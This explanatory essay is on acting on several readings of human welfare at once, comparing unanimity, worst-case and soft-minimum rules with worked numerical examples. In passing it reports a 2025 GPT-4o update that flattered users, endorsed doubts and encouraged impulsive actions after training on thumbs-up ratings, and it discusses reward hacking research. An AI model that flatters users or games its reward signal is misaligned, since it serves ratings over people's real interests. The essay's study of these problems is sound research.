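# Acting on several readings of human welfare at once: unanimity, worst-case and soft-minimum rules

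## Why might an AI need several readings of human welfare?

Human welfare, or well-being, is how well people's lives go for them. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have proposed many ways to make that idea precise, and each one is called a *reading* of welfare here. One reading counts pleasure and pain. Another relies on people's own judgment of their lives, which surveys call life satisfaction. A third checks whether people have goods such as health, friendship and knowledge.

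In ordinary circumstances, different readings of human welfare usually rise and fall together. Someone who recovers from a long illness tends to feel better, to be more satisfied with life and to have more of the goods on any sensible list. A government or company that only meets cases like this can use whichever reading is easiest to measure. A powerful AI system might face other cases. It could produce entertainment, drugs or schooling that greatly raise welfare on one reading but lower it on another, and the choice of reading would then determine what sort of lives people lead. The AI could try to work out which reading is correct and pursue that. A more cautious approach is to keep several readings and act on all of them at once, for example by making only changes that are improvements on every reading.

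### Happiness as a bundle of features

The case for caution starts from an account of happiness by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He treats "happiness" as a label for features that normally occur together, including a feeling of contentment, certain chemicals in the brain, smiles, success, and answering "I am happy" in a survey. Some of these features are so constant that nobody thinks to mention them, such as having a body and a continuous memory.

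The features we associate with happiness do not always occur together. A person with paralysed facial muscles can be happy without smiling. A one-line computer program can print "I am happy" for ever, and few people would call it happy. Reasonable people might disagree about whether a person who cannot form new memories can be happy. The answer matters much more when an AI has the job of increasing happiness than when the question is only how to use a word. If the AI's definition leaves out people who cannot form new memories, it gives their contentment no weight and may sacrifice it for any gain elsewhere.

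Armstrong gives a simple example of how an AI could end up with several readings of human welfare. A *reward function* is the numerical score that developers train or instruct an AI system to maximise. Suppose an AI deals with people one at a time, and each person finishes by clicking either "I'm happy" or "I'm disappointed". The developers set the reward at 1 for a happy click and 0 for a disappointed one. Later the AI gains the ability to detect smiles, and it finds in its records that the people who smiled were almost exactly the people who clicked "I'm happy". A reward function for smiles now fits the records about as well as one for clicks, and so do many mixtures of the two.

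As long as whatever produces more clicks also produces more smiles, it doesn't matter which of the two an AI pursues. But then one person smiles and leaves without clicking anything, and another clicks at random out of boredom. Armstrong calls this *splintering*. Features that a concept bundled together stop occurring together, and a reward defined on the bundle no longer has a clear meaning. Splintering can happen when an AI learns more about the world, when it moves to a new setting, or when its own actions break a correlation.

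*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer co-authored by Armstrong, gives an example from medicine. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, since everything else about death followed from it. Then surgeons learned to replace hearts. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Doctors moved to a definition based on the brain, and a technology for repairing brains would force them to change it again.

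Most people accept the newer definition of death, but not every concept has one obvious successor. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong points out that the everyday idea of temperature split into two, the quantity that physicists define and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. Welfare looks more like temperature, because several readings have a fair claim to be what people meant all along.

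There is some evidence that trained systems settle on one of several features that occur together in training, without any sign of trouble. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns a reward by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. Throughout training, going right had always led to the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right anyway. These were small game-playing agents, so the result does not show what a system able to detect the ambiguity would do. Armstrong wants systems to detect it, and he described to AXRP a test that uses pictures of smiling faces captioned "happy" and unsmiling faces captioned "sad". When the system then meets faces with the wrong captions, its task is to generate several candidate rewards, one for expressions and one for captions, instead of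 adopting just one.

The click example has a rough real-life counterpart. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users had liked it in small trials before the launch, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI launched it and began to withdraw it three days later. The company believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and several changes were made at once, so we cannot tell from this episode how much the ratings did alone. It does fit a pattern that *Positive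 Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at AI companies and universities, describes as common, in which people prefer something other than what is good for them, such as flattery over truth.

### Three families of theories

The main readings of human welfare come from a long philosophical debate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts them into three standard families. Hedonist theories hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories hold that it is getting what one wants or, in more careful versions, what one would want for one's life as a whole if fully informed. Objective list theories hold that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for a person whether or not that person enjoys or wants them. Laukkonen and colleagues add a fourth family, perfectionist theories, in which a good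 life consists in exercising human capacities well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead treats perfectionism as one explanation of why items belong on an objective list. *Positive Alignment* declines to choose among the families and warns that a system that optimises a single proxy, such as happiness, may distort the flourishing it is meant to serve.

The best-known case in which these families of theories conflict is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine gives a person, for the rest of her life, whatever experiences she would value most, such as writing a great novel. It never breaks down, and she does not know that she is on it. Her pleasure is as high as it could be, but her desire to write a great novel goes unfulfilled because she has written nothing, and she lacks most of the goods on a typical objective list. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake.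 Hedonists can answer that this intuition is unreliable, because people get more pleasure from activities they believe matter for their own sake, so the belief may be useful without being true. Philosophers have not resolved this dispute.

Surveys show that different readings of welfare tend to go together, though less closely than one might expect. In *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*, Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from about 197,000 people in 22 countries. On a scale where 1 means that two measures move in perfect step and 0 means no linear relation, life satisfaction had an average correlation of 0.71 with how happy people usually feel, 0.52 with meaning and purpose, 0.46 with health, 0.46 with close relationships and 0.30 with character. Its average correlation with the other indicators also varied a good deal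 by country, and was 0.72 in Hong Kong but 0.24 in Kenya.

This evidence is limited in two ways. Each person rated every item herself, in the same interview and on the same 0 to 10 scale, which probably makes the answers look more alike than the underlying conditions are. The survey also compares different people at one time, so it cannot show what would happen to relationships or health if someone pushed satisfaction as high as possible, as an AI would. There are hints that the measures can diverge at scale. Padgett and colleagues note that meaning and satisfaction with relationships seem to be higher in middle-income countries than in rich ones. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, advises national statisticians to measure people's evaluation of their lives, their feelings and their sense of living well as distinct components, and warns that trends in such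 measures may diverge from other measures of progress.

Even perfect data of this kind would not settle which reading is welfare. As long as the readings move together, they all fit the data equally well, so more records of ordinary life give no reason to prefer one of them. Researchers could see from the records when the readings differ, but they still could not tell which one is welfare, because nobody has an independent measure of welfare to check them against. If they asked the woman on the experience machine how satisfied she was with her life, for example, they would learn her reported satisfaction, which is one of the readings in dispute.

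An AI could ask people what they want, and often that would help, since some ambiguities exist only because nobody has spelled out the answer. In other cases people have no settled view, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. Armstrong warns that an AI that can predict which wording will draw which answer comes close to choosing its own reward function and getting humans to approve it. For these cases, he proposes that the AI accept that the concept can be extended in several ways and act on a conservative mixture of them.

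### A running example

Any rule for acting on several readings at once needs a *candidate set*, the readings it takes into account. Some rules also need a *baseline*, usually the status quo, to compare a proposed change with. The candidate set in the table below has three readings: felt pleasure, reported life satisfaction, and a list of goods such as health, friendship and knowledge. Reported satisfaction is a rough stand-in for desire-based readings, since it records a person's own judgment of her life and not whether she got each thing she wanted. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

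| Option | Felt pleasure | Reported life satisfaction | List of goods | Lowest reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A: better primary care | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.33 |
| B: immersive entertainment for most of the day | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| C: a demanding education programme | 4 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| D: quieter streets | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If A and D were the only alternatives to the status quo, the choice of reading would not matter, because A scores highest on all three. With B and C also available, an AI that maximised felt pleasure would choose B, and one that maximised either of the other readings would choose C.

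Armstrong has suggested a way to measure how far a reward has splintered, and the table is small enough to work it through. Give each reading r a weight w(r). Let m(r) be the highest score on r that the AI could reach by pursuing r alone, and let m(Σ w(r)·r) be the highest weighted average that it could reach with a single choice. The measure is the gap between them:

Σ w(r)·m(r) − m(Σ w(r)·r)

In Armstrong's version, a reading gets more weight if it fits the training data better or is simpler to state. This example weights the three readings equally, at one third each. With only the status quo, A and D available, the best scores on the three readings are 6, 6 and 7, which average 6.33. Option A also averages 6.33, so the gap is zero. With B and C added, the best scores are 9, 7 and 10, which average 8.67, while the best single option, C, averages 7. The gap is now 1.67. The readings have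 not changed, so the whole increase comes from the new options.

Three rules for choosing in this situation give different results:

- **The unanimity rule** says to make a change only if every reading in the candidate set rises. It permits A and D. It blocks B, which lowers the list of goods from 5 to 3, and C, which lowers felt pleasure from 5 to 4.
- **The worst-case rule**, also called maximin, says to choose the option whose lowest reading is highest. It picks A, whose lowest reading is 6. A milder relative, the soft minimum, is an average that gives low readings extra weight.
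- **The equal-weight average** says to choose the option with the highest average reading. It picks C, at 7 against 6.33 for A. This is the simplest case of a probability-weighted rule, in which each reading counts according to how likely it is to be the right one.

The unanimity rule is also called the Pareto rule across readings, a name that can mislead. In economics, a Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, so it requires agreement among people. The unanimity rule instead requires agreement among readings, so it applies even to a single person, whose life may look better on one reading and worse on another. When the readings describe a whole population, the rule doesn't guarantee that no individual is made worse off. For example, better primary care paid for by a tax on one group could raise the population's score on every reading and still leave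 members of that group worse off.

The rules disagree over C, the education programme, because it lowers pleasure by one point but raises satisfaction by two and the score on the list of goods by five. The average therefore rises. The worst-case rule compares C's lowest score, 4, with A's lowest score, 6, and ignores C's 10. The unanimity rule rejects C because pleasure falls below the baseline, however large the other gains. The average and the worst-case rule both assume that a 6 for pleasure and a 6 for friendship and health mean the same amount of welfare. That comparison makes sense only after someone sets the zero point and unit of each reading, a step known as *normalisation*. The unanimity rule does not need this step because it only checks whether each reading goes up.

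## What does it mean to act only when every reading improves?

The unanimity rule compares an option x with the baseline b. If r(x) stands for the score of x on reading r, the rule permits a change from b to x only when

r(x) > r(b) for every reading r in the candidate set.

Economists often use a looser version, which lets some readings stay the same as long as none falls and at least one rises. The two versions differ only when a reading stays the same, so the strict one is enough here.

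The same test can compare any two options. In the running example, better primary care (A) beats quieter streets (D) on every reading, and both beat the status quo. The test ranks only these three of the ten possible pairs among the five options. Immersive entertainment (B) scores higher than the education programme (C) on felt pleasure but lower on the other two readings, so the test ranks neither above the other. Mathematicians call a ranking with gaps like this a *partial ordering*. It is still consistent, because if x beats y on every reading and y beats z on every reading, then x beats z on every reading.

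Suppose a survey recorded felt pleasure from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 and left the other two readings alone. The equal-weight average would switch from C to B, because pleasure would outweigh the other two. The worst-case rule would switch from A to C, whose lowest score would now be 7, against 6 for A. The unanimity rule's verdicts would not change, because the rule needs no common scale and depends only on the order of the scores within each reading. For the same reason, it does not distinguish a one-point loss from a catastrophic one.

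### Options that the rule leaves unranked

Unranked options are not necessarily equal. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains a standard check called the small improvement test. If B and C were equally good, a slightly better version of B would have to be better than C. But if we raise each of B's scores by a tenth of a point, B still scores lower than C on satisfaction and on the list of goods, so the pair stays unranked. Some unranked choices are also easy. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better on one objective, so a rule that requires every objective to agree cannot rank them, although any person can.

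Engineers who work with several objectives therefore tend to use the test to shorten a list, then make the final choice some other way. Wang describes a study of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. The researchers simulated hundreds of rules and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distances for each. They could then discard any rule that another rule beat on these measures. They left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers.

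The unanimity rule can produce contradictions unless a change it blocks counts as unranked rather than worse. *The preference lattice* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) gives an example about people who must agree, and it works just as well for readings. Take two existing arrangements, X and Z, and two reforms, W and Y. The first reading ranks them W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the second ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Suppose a reform ranks above an existing arrangement if both readings favour it, and below it otherwise. Both readings favour W over X and Y over Z, so W ranks above X and Y above Z. Only one favours Y over X, so X ranks above Y. Only one favours W over Z, so Z ranks above W. The ranking is therefore circular, and an AI that acted on it could cycle through the four options forever.

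### The guarantee

In return for its caution, the unanimity rule offers a guarantee. Suppose nobody knows which reading is right, but true welfare W is some weighted average of the readings in the candidate set:

W(x) = Σ w(r)·r(x), where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

This covers the case in which one reading is simply correct, since that reading can have a weight of 1 and the others 0. The change in true welfare is then

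W(x) − W(b) = Σ w(r)·[r(x) − r(b)].

If every reading rises, every bracket is positive. No weight is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive and true welfare rises, whatever the weights are. The sum lies between the smallest and the largest of the individual gains. Better primary care raises the three readings by 1, 1 and 2 points, so it raises true welfare by between 1 and 2 points.

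The argument extends beyond averages to any formula that rises whenever all the readings it combines rise. It would hold, for instance, if a life were only as good as its lowest reading. It fails if raising one reading too far can lower overall welfare, for example if pleasure beyond some point made a life worse. It also fails if welfare depends on something that no reading in the candidate set measures.

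Conversely, if one reading falls, the change is harmful under a weighting that puts all the weight on that reading. Less extreme weightings can also make it harmful. Suppose pleasure has weight p and the other two readings share the rest equally. The education programme, with its changes of −1, +2 and +5, then alters true welfare by 3.5 − 4.5p, which is negative once p exceeds about 78%. By the same calculation, the immersive entertainment is harmful once the list of goods has a weight above about 56%.

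The unanimity rule therefore allows a change only if it is an improvement under every possible weighting of the readings. Someone who gave pleasure half the weight would expect the education programme to raise true welfare by 1.25 points. Under the rule she would still have to reject it, because someone who gave pleasure almost all the weight would expect it to lower welfare.

### Between unanimity and a complete ranking

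Economists faced this problem earlier when comparing the welfare of different people, rather than different readings of welfare. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that the literature had concentrated on two extremes, in which economists can compare people's welfare either fully or not at all. If they cannot compare it at all, a Pareto improvement is about the only change they can safely call better. Sen thought that many ordinary judgments fall between these extremes. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gave the example of the emperor Nero. We can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we cannot compare everyone's welfare exactly.

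Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explains how Sen made this idea precise. Sen adds up people's welfare using weights, but specifies only a range of weights because the right ones are unknown. One state of affairs ranks above another if its weighted total is higher for every weighting in the range. If the range includes all possible weightings, the result is the bare Pareto ordering. Narrowing the range allows more pairs of states to be ranked, until a single weighting gives a complete ranking.

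The method carries over directly to readings of welfare. The table below applies it to the running example.

| Weightings admitted | Pairs ranked, out of 10 | B (entertainment) against the status quo | C (education) against the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 3 | Unranked | Unranked |
| No reading above 60% | 4 | Unranked | Better |
| No reading above 40% | 7 | Better | Better |
| Exactly one third each | 10 | Better | Better |

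Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, developed a nested series of such orderings and asked how much comparison it takes to rank a given pair of states. In the running example, the education programme beats the status quo if everyone gives each reading less than two thirds of the weight. The entertainment needs a much stronger assumption, that everyone gives each reading less than four ninths. An AI could report this limit with its recommendation, so that people could see how much they would have to agree on before accepting the change.

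Sen argued that quite limited comparisons are often enough to reach a decision. They have two drawbacks when applied to readings of welfare. A 60% limit on weights has no clear meaning until someone has fixed the unit of each reading, so the rule needs a common scale as soon as weights are restricted. The table also shows that by the time the ranking is nearly complete, it counts an entertainment that lowers the list-of-goods reading as an improvement.

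Later economists have used the same idea when they were unsure how to judge a whole society. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) point out that a planner's aims are seldom precise enough to pick out a single formula for social welfare. Economists therefore often use a unanimity ordering, which ranks one option above another only when every acceptable formula does. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, apply this approach to disagreements about how much inequality matters, and suggest using it for pandemic response and global environmental policy.

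A unanimity ordering can require infinitely many formulas to agree, but checking a few may be enough. Lorenz dominance, for example, ranks one income distribution above another only when an infinite family of inequality measures agrees. According to *Approximating unanimity orderings*, a study of 80 countries, three or four measures can predict this ranking with 99% accuracy, as long as two of them concentrate on the extreme top and bottom of the distribution. For weighted averages of readings, checking each reading gives an exact answer. Each reading is itself a weighted average, with all the weight on that reading, and if every reading rises, so does every average.

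### Agreement among idealised wishes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is an early AI safety proposal for acting on agreement. Under this proposal, according to the entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* in Arbital, an online guide to AI alignment, a very advanced AI would work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, and had better knowledge and control of themselves. It would act to the extent that most people, idealised in this way, would want the same things. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, for example, and the AI could act on that even if they disagreed about much else.

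Yudkowsky's proposal differs from the unanimity rule in two important ways. It depends on agreement among people instead of among readings, as the Pareto criterion in economics does, and it needs only most people to agree, so a single dissenter has no veto. Nobody has to write down a candidate set of readings in advance, but the AI has to predict the wishes of people who do not exist, and those predictions would be hard to check. The AI may also find little agreement. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values do not converge among the main problems, and notes that Yudkowsky considered the 2004 version obsolete almost immediately. The proposal is meant as an aim only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target.

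### The choice of baseline

The unanimity rule guarantees only that an option is better than the baseline, so the choice of baseline affects what the rule permits. Two natural baselines are the present state of affairs and what would happen if the AI did nothing. Suppose that, without intervention, felt pleasure would drop to 3.5 while the other two readings stayed at 5. Compared with that forecast, the education programme raises every reading, because its pleasure score is 4, so the rule permits it. If life would instead improve to 6.5 on every reading without intervention, the rule would block better primary care, which it permits when the baseline is the present.

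Neither baseline is safe in every case. If the baseline is the present, an AI can let every reading decline without breaking the rule, since the rule governs only the changes the AI makes. If the baseline is a forecast, an AI that makes its own forecast can get more actions permitted by predicting that things will go badly. Researchers who train AI systems on several objectives at once face the same difficulty. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list the choice of a zero point for each objective, such as the "default course of the world", as an open question in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*.

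Any baseline close to the present also favours existing arrangements. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) criticise the ordinary Pareto criterion in economics on these grounds: improvements that harm nobody are rare, and rejecting all other policies amounts to defending the status quo. When the rule is applied to readings of welfare, this bias can be worse for people who are badly off. Sen points out that people who live with lasting deprivation, such as women in a society with entrenched gender inequality, may adjust their desires to what seems possible. Their reported satisfaction may then be fairly high. If schooling improved their health and knowledge but also raised their expectations, their satisfaction could fall, and the unanimity rule would block the schooling.

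### Expected and actual outcomes

An AI rarely knows exactly what a change will do, so it has to apply the rule to forecasts. If each score is an expected value, meaning an average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, the proof still works and expected true welfare rises, but actual welfare may fall. Suppose a new treatment has a 90% chance of raising all three readings from 5 to 7 and a 10% chance of lowering them all to 1. Every expected score rises to 6.4, so the rule permits the treatment despite the 10% chance that every reading gets worse.

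When outcomes are uncertain, the rule can permit a change that it would block if the AI knew which outcome would follow. Suppose two readings both score 5, and a change has an even chance of moving them to (9, 3) or (3, 9). Both expected scores are 6, so the rule permits the change, even though one reading falls in either outcome. If one of the two readings is the right one, true welfare falls half the time. An AI could instead require every reading to rise in every possible outcome, but it would then have to refuse a vaccine with any risk of a serious side effect.

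### The order of changes

Each permitted change raises every reading, so a series of them always leaves every reading higher than it was at the start. But the final result can depend on which change comes first. From (5, 5), the rule permits a move to either (8, 5.5) or (5.5, 8). After either move it blocks the other, since switching would lower one reading from 8 to 5.5. Whoever chooses which proposal the AI considers first, including the AI itself, can therefore determine the result.

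A hasty first step can also rule out something better. Suppose (7.5, 7.5) becomes available soon after the AI has moved from (5, 5) to (8, 5.5). The rule would have permitted that option from (5, 5), but now blocks it because it would lower the first reading by half a point. Comparing every change with the original starting point would fix this, but it would also permit a move from (8, 8) down to (5.1, 5.1), which loses almost all of the progress. It is better to consider all the available options together before moving, though the AI would still need another rule to choose between (8, 5.5) and (5.5, 8).

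### Why agreement has to be checked change by change

A theorem about reward functions suggests that researchers can almost never establish once and for all that two readings are safe substitutes, meaning that an AI could pursue either one without making the other worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if some change in an agent's *policy* raises the expected score on one and lowers it on the other. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and it may involve chance. If no such change exists, the pair is *unhackable*, and the two are safe substitutes.

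"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected score on one while lowering it on the other. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies that may involve chance, a pair is unhackable only if one of the functions is constant, so that every policy scores the same, or if the two rank all policies in exactly the same order. An agent's expected score is a sum in which the reward for each action in each situation is weighted by how often the agent takes that action there. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in which behaviour can shift to raise the score. When two such directions differ, some small shift raises one score and lowers the other. An agent that can randomise can make that shift by slightly adjusting how often it takes each action. Considering only policies that score close to the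 maximum on one of the rewards does not remove the problem.

Without randomisation, non-trivial pairs do exist. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is a safe stand-in for the owner's wishes, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans would raise this reward and leave the owner worse off. A reward for the attic alone is unsafe because it favours cleaning only the attic over cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner would prefer the reverse.

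The running example shows that readings can agree on certain outcomes and still disagree on gambles. All three readings rank the status quo, quieter streets and better primary care in the same order. A gamble with a 40% chance of better primary care and a 60% chance of no change has an expected score of 5.4 for felt pleasure and 5.8 for the list of goods, while quieter streets score 5.5 on both. Quieter streets are therefore better than the gamble for felt pleasure but worse for the list of goods, even though both readings rank the gamble's possible outcomes in the same order.

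The theorem covers only environments with finitely many situations and actions. Skalse and colleagues also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since a single pair of wrongly ordered policies makes two rewards hackable even if no training process would ever come across it. In experiments by other researchers that they cite, optimising a deliberately imperfect reward led to reward hacking in five settings out of nine. So a hackable pair of rewards does not always cause trouble in practice, but past agreement between two readings does not prove that the next change will raise both. People choosing from a short, fixed list of options can compare the scores on every reading once, but an AI that can invent new options or combine old ones has to repeat the comparison for each change it considers.

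## How does maximising the worst reading, or a soft minimum, work?

The unanimity rule leaves many pairs of options unranked, so an AI that has to choose between them needs something more. The worst-case rule judges each option by its lowest reading. It says to choose the option x for which

min r(x), taken over every reading r in the candidate set,

is highest. In the running example, this puts all five options in order, from better primary care (A) through quieter streets (D), the status quo and the education programme (C) to the immersive entertainment (B).

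The worst-case rule can favour a change that the unanimity rule blocks. Suppose two readings stand at 3 and 9, and an AI could move them both to 5. The worst-case rule favours the move because the lowest reading would rise from 3 to 5. The unanimity rule blocks it because the second reading would fall by four points. If the first reading has weight w in true welfare and the second has weight 1 − w, the move changes true welfare by 2w − 4(1 − w), which is negative when w is below two thirds. The worst-case rule favours every change that the unanimity rule permits, because if every reading rises, the lowest one rises too.

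The worst-case rule also offers a guarantee. If true welfare is a weighted average of the readings, an option's true welfare can't be lower than its lowest reading, so the rule picks the option with the highest guaranteed minimum. It ignores the higher readings, however, so it treats (4, 4, 4) and (4, 9, 9) as equally good. A common fix, called leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest readings, but it still ranks (4.1, 4.1, 4.1) above (4, 9, 9).

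### Choosing under a set of probability distributions

The best-known justification for a rule like this comes from decision theory and starts from a puzzle about bets. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. A second contains 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they must bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because if red is less than 50% likely, black must be more than 50% likely, and a bet on black there should look better than a bet on the first urn.

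In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed that people in this situation consider a set of probability distributions instead of just one, work out a bet's expected utility under each, and judge the bet by the lowest result. If someone thinks that anything from 40 to 60 red balls is possible, a $100 bet on the second urn has a worst-case expected value of $40 for either colour, compared with $50 for the first urn. *Great Expectations. Part II*, a paper that compares decision rules, describes this rule as a hybrid of expected utility and maximin. It is the same as ordinary expected utility when the set contains only one distribution, and the same as the plain worst-case rule when the set contains every possible distribution.

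Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which preferences the rule describes. Anyone who meets their conditions chooses as if ranking options by their lowest expected utility over some set of distributions. Some of the conditions are standard, such as a complete and consistent ranking of the options. The two more distinctive ones are that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome must not change their order, and that a person who is indifferent between two options must not rank a half-and-half mixture of them below either one. Economists still build on the model. For example, *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) uses it to study decisions that depend on data not yet seen.

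When the model is applied to welfare, the uncertainty is about which reading is right instead of the colour of the ball. An option's score on a reading is its payoff if that reading is right, and a probability distribution is a set of weights on the readings. If the AI allows every possible weighting, an option's lowest weighted average is its lowest score on any single reading. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023) proves the same point about shocks to a balance sheet. Allowing every probability mixture of the shocks gives the same worst case as taking them one at a time, because an average is never worse than the worst thing in it.

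Allowing fewer weightings makes the rule milder. Suppose no reading may have more than 60% of the weight. The worst case for the education programme puts 60% on pleasure and 40% on satisfaction, which gives 5.2, while better primary care scores at least 6. If the limit is 40%, the education programme's worst score is 6.4 and that of better primary care is 6.2, so the choice switches to the education programme. The two tie when the limit is about 43%.

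### Why complete a unanimity ranking this way?

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, connect the worst-case rule to the unanimity rule. They distinguish choices that a person can convince others are right from choices that others cannot convince her are wrong. They use unanimity for the first kind, so one option beats another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set. Because people still have to choose between options that this rule leaves unranked, Gilboa and colleagues ask how someone might complete the ranking.

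Their main result depends on two links between the incomplete ranking and the complete one. First, the complete ranking must agree with every unanimous verdict. Second, under a condition they call Caution, the person must rank a sure option at least as high as an uncertain one, unless the uncertain option is at least as good under every distribution. A sure option is one whose value is the same under every distribution. Given these links and some standard conditions, the complete ranking must follow the worst-case rule.

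Quieter streets are a sure option in the running example because they score 5.5 on every reading. The education programme beats them on satisfaction and on the list of goods but not on pleasure, so under Caution it ranks no higher than quieter streets, however large its other gains. Anyone who finds this unreasonable has to reject Caution. Gilboa and colleagues call Caution a much more demanding assumption than the first link, and report that critics often find worst-case evaluation unreasonable. One alternative they mention is to apply the worst-case rule to only some of the distributions, as the 40% limit does.

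The condition on mixtures means that the worst-case rule, like the unanimity rule, can favour a gamble that leaves one reading low however it turns out. A coin toss between the entertainment, at (9, 6, 3), and the education programme, at (4, 7, 10), has an expected score of 6.5 on all three readings, which beats the lowest reading of 6 for better primary care. An AI that applies the worst-case rule to expected scores would toss the coin, even though it ranks both options last on their own, and the lowest reading would then be 3 or 4. An AI could avoid this by finding the lowest reading in each outcome before averaging. The coin toss would then score 3.5, and the AI would choose better primary care.

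### The soft minimum

The soft minimum keeps the emphasis on low readings but lets the others count for something. For n readings with scores u₁ to uₙ, it is

M = −(1/β) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(−β uᵢ)].

The formula turns each score into exp(−β uᵢ), a positive number that is larger when the score is lower, then averages these numbers and converts the average back into a score. With the sharpness parameter β set at 1, the education programme's scores of 4, 7 and 10 become about 0.0183, 0.0009 and 0.00005. Their average is 0.0064, and minus the logarithm of that is 5.05.

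M always lies between the minimum and the plain mean. Every term exp(−β uᵢ) is at most as large as the term for the lowest score, so their average is too, and therefore M cannot be below the minimum. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, and therefore M cannot be above the mean. There is also a limit on how far M can rise above the minimum. The sum is at least as large as the single term for the lowest score, which gives

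M ≤ min + (ln n)/β.

With three readings, ln n is about 1.10, so the soft minimum is at most 1.10 points above the strict minimum at β = 1 and at most 0.11 points above it at β = 10.

| β | A: primary care | B: entertainment | C: education | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (the mean) | 6.33 | 6.00 | 7.00 | C |
| 0.1 | 6.32 | 5.70 | 6.70 | C |
| 0.24 | 6.31 | 5.31 | 6.31 | A and C about equal |
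| 0.5 | 6.28 | 4.71 | 5.71 | A |
| 1 | 6.24 | 4.05 | 5.05 | A |
| Very large (the minimum) | 6.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | A |

The status quo and quieter streets score 5 and 5.5 at every β, because each has the same score on all three readings. Better primary care (A) overtakes the education programme (C) at β ≈ 0.24. This is the only nonzero solution of exp(2β) + exp(−4β) = 2, which comes from setting the two options' sums equal and cancelling the term for the score of 7 that they share. For small β, M is approximately the mean minus β/2 times the variance of the scores. The education programme has a variance of 6, against 0.22 for better primary care, so its M falls much faster as β rises.

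In the table, the education programme is also exactly one point ahead of the entertainment at every β, because its scores of 4, 7 and 10 are the entertainment's scores of 3, 6 and 9 plus one, in a different order across the readings. The unanimity rule leaves this pair unranked. The soft minimum can rank it only because it treats a score of 3 for the list of goods as interchangeable with a score of 3 for pleasure.

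### An opponent who pays to shift the weight

The soft minimum has a second form that makes it easier to see what β does. Imagine the AI chooses an option, and an opponent then chooses the weights on the readings to make the weighted average as low as possible. If the opponent can choose freely, all the weight goes on the lowest reading and the result is the strict minimum. Now suppose the opponent instead minimises the weighted average plus a penalty for moving away from equal weights. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another. For weights q₁ to qₙ compared with equal weights, the divergence is Σ qᵢ ln(n qᵢ), which is 0 if the weights stay equal and ln n if all the weight goes on one reading.

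The soft minimum is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

M = min over q of [Σ qᵢ uᵢ + (1/β) Σ qᵢ ln(n qᵢ)].

The opponent does best by making each weight proportional to exp(−β uᵢ). For the education programme at β = 1, about 95% of the weight goes to pleasure, 5% to satisfaction and 0.2% to the list of goods. The weighted average falls from 7 to 4.16 and the penalty adds 0.89, which gives the same total of 5.05 as before. At β = 0.24 the penalty for any given shift in weight is about four times as large, so the opponent puts only 58% on pleasure.

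This form also explains the two upper limits on M. The opponent can keep the weights equal, which gives the mean, or put all the weight on the lowest reading, which gives the minimum plus (ln n)/β. M is the lowest value the opponent can reach, so it can't exceed either of these.

Each reading's weight is the rate at which the soft minimum rises as that reading's score improves. At β = 1, raising the education programme's pleasure score by a tenth of a point raises its soft minimum by nearly a tenth. The same increase in its score on the list of goods adds only about 0.0002. Unlike the strict minimum, the soft minimum always rises when any reading improves, but for an option with uneven scores the rise may be too small to affect any decision.

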